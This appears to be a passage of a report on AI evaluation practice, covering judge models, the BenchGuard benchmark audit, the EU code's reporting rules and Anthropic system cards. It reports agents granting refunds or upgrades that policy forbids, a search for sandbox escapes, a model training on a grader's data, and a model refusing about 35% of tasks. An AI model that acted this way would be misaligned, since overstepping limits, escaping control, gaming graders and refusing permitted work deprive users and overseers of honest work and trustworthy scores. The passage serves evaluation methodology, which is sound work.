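Kirgis and colleagues checked whether agents with similar scores differed in the harm they caused. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a judge model to look for cases in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

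A common objection is that a judge reading long transcripts can make mistakes, so someone has to evaluate the judge too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. For rare and serious incidents, they advise designing the search to miss as little as possible, since people can check the few cases it flags. Checking by hand gets harder at scale. In Anthropic's search for sandbox escapes, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is under 2%, but far too many for people to read, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the review.

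### Auditing a benchmark before anyone runs it

Some faults are visible before any agent runs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that compares the parts of a benchmark task with each other. It gives a language model the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment description in one prompt. The model works out what the task requires, checks the other parts against that, merges findings with the same cause and cites evidence for each. BenchGuard also runs simple automatic checks.

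One task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 scientific data tasks, asked for a list of drugs written in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures. The grading script searched the answer for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Nine subject experts had helped validate the benchmark, but BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed.

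BIXBench provides a fairer test of what BenchGuard misses, using 50 bioinformatics tasks in which other experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Together, five models identified 20 of the 24 problems exactly (83%), and the best single model identified 13 (54%). The audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. All five models also detected that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error the experts hadn't flagged.

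The price doesn't include people's time. The five models produced 383 findings with many duplicates, and their confidence scores aren't calibrated, so an expert has to decide which findings are real. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the 272 findings that matched no known problem, and ended up with five clusters of strong suspicions.

Most of the example defects published for BenchGuard make correct work fail. Its categories include grading scripts that check too little, the fault that matters most for a safety suite, but these results give little evidence of how reliably it finds them. It also doesn't cover interactive tasks without a fixed way to verify the result, which rules out some agent safety tests. At this price, though, a team has little reason not to run such an audit before the first evaluation and read transcripts after it.

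### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet them. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

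The code requires internal validity (results free of flaws in method), external validity (results that carry over to real use) and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three standards for EU evaluations, plus a fourth, portability. The code gives examples of ways to demonstrate internal validity, such as large samples, repeated runs and detailed inspection of transcripts, but a developer may choose others.

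Before placing a model on the market, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and it must justify the release with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

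Five samples are a weak check for missing results. If 5% of runs crashed and were counted as safe, five random samples would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them. It would take about 60 samples to raise that chance to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need a reason.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. A developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Reports of serious incidents must note any missing information.

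The code has no matching rule for ordinary evaluations. Neither the requirements for the report nor the appendix on evaluations calls for the number of runs that crashed, the number the grader couldn't score, or the number the developer left out and why. A regulator could argue that an explanation of how the developer scored an evaluation should cover exclusions, but a developer could answer that a crashed run has no result to report. Adding a sentence that requires the number of planned, completed, graded and excluded runs would resolve this disagreement, and most harnesses could produce those numbers automatically.

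### What Anthropic's system cards report

The system cards that Anthropic publishes about new models show some of these practices. In a test of automated influence campaigns described in the September 2026 card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Giving the reason is good practice, but because the score suggested danger, the result should prompt a better test and shouldn't be read as reassurance.

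*Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two ways in which the model cheated on research tasks. In one, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded all such trials from the final scores. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure honest research ability, but readers need to know how many trials were excluded to judge how much the exclusions affected the score. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic went further. It removed leaked answers, reran the affected problems and reported that 8 of the 11 answers were still correct.

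A model's result can also be missing when another model's answer appears in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response, so a harness that read only responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators noticed this and compared the tasks that only Fable 5 worked on separately from those that both models worked on.

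Outside critics have also found weaknesses in the cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of that card's reassuring conclusions rest on evaluations that the card's own findings call into question. The critic says that "the card's reassurance outruns the evidence" in places, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

A report can describe an accurate score incorrectly. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a grading change for one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that didn't yet include it. If a harness stores the grader version with every result, the report's writer can check the description against it.
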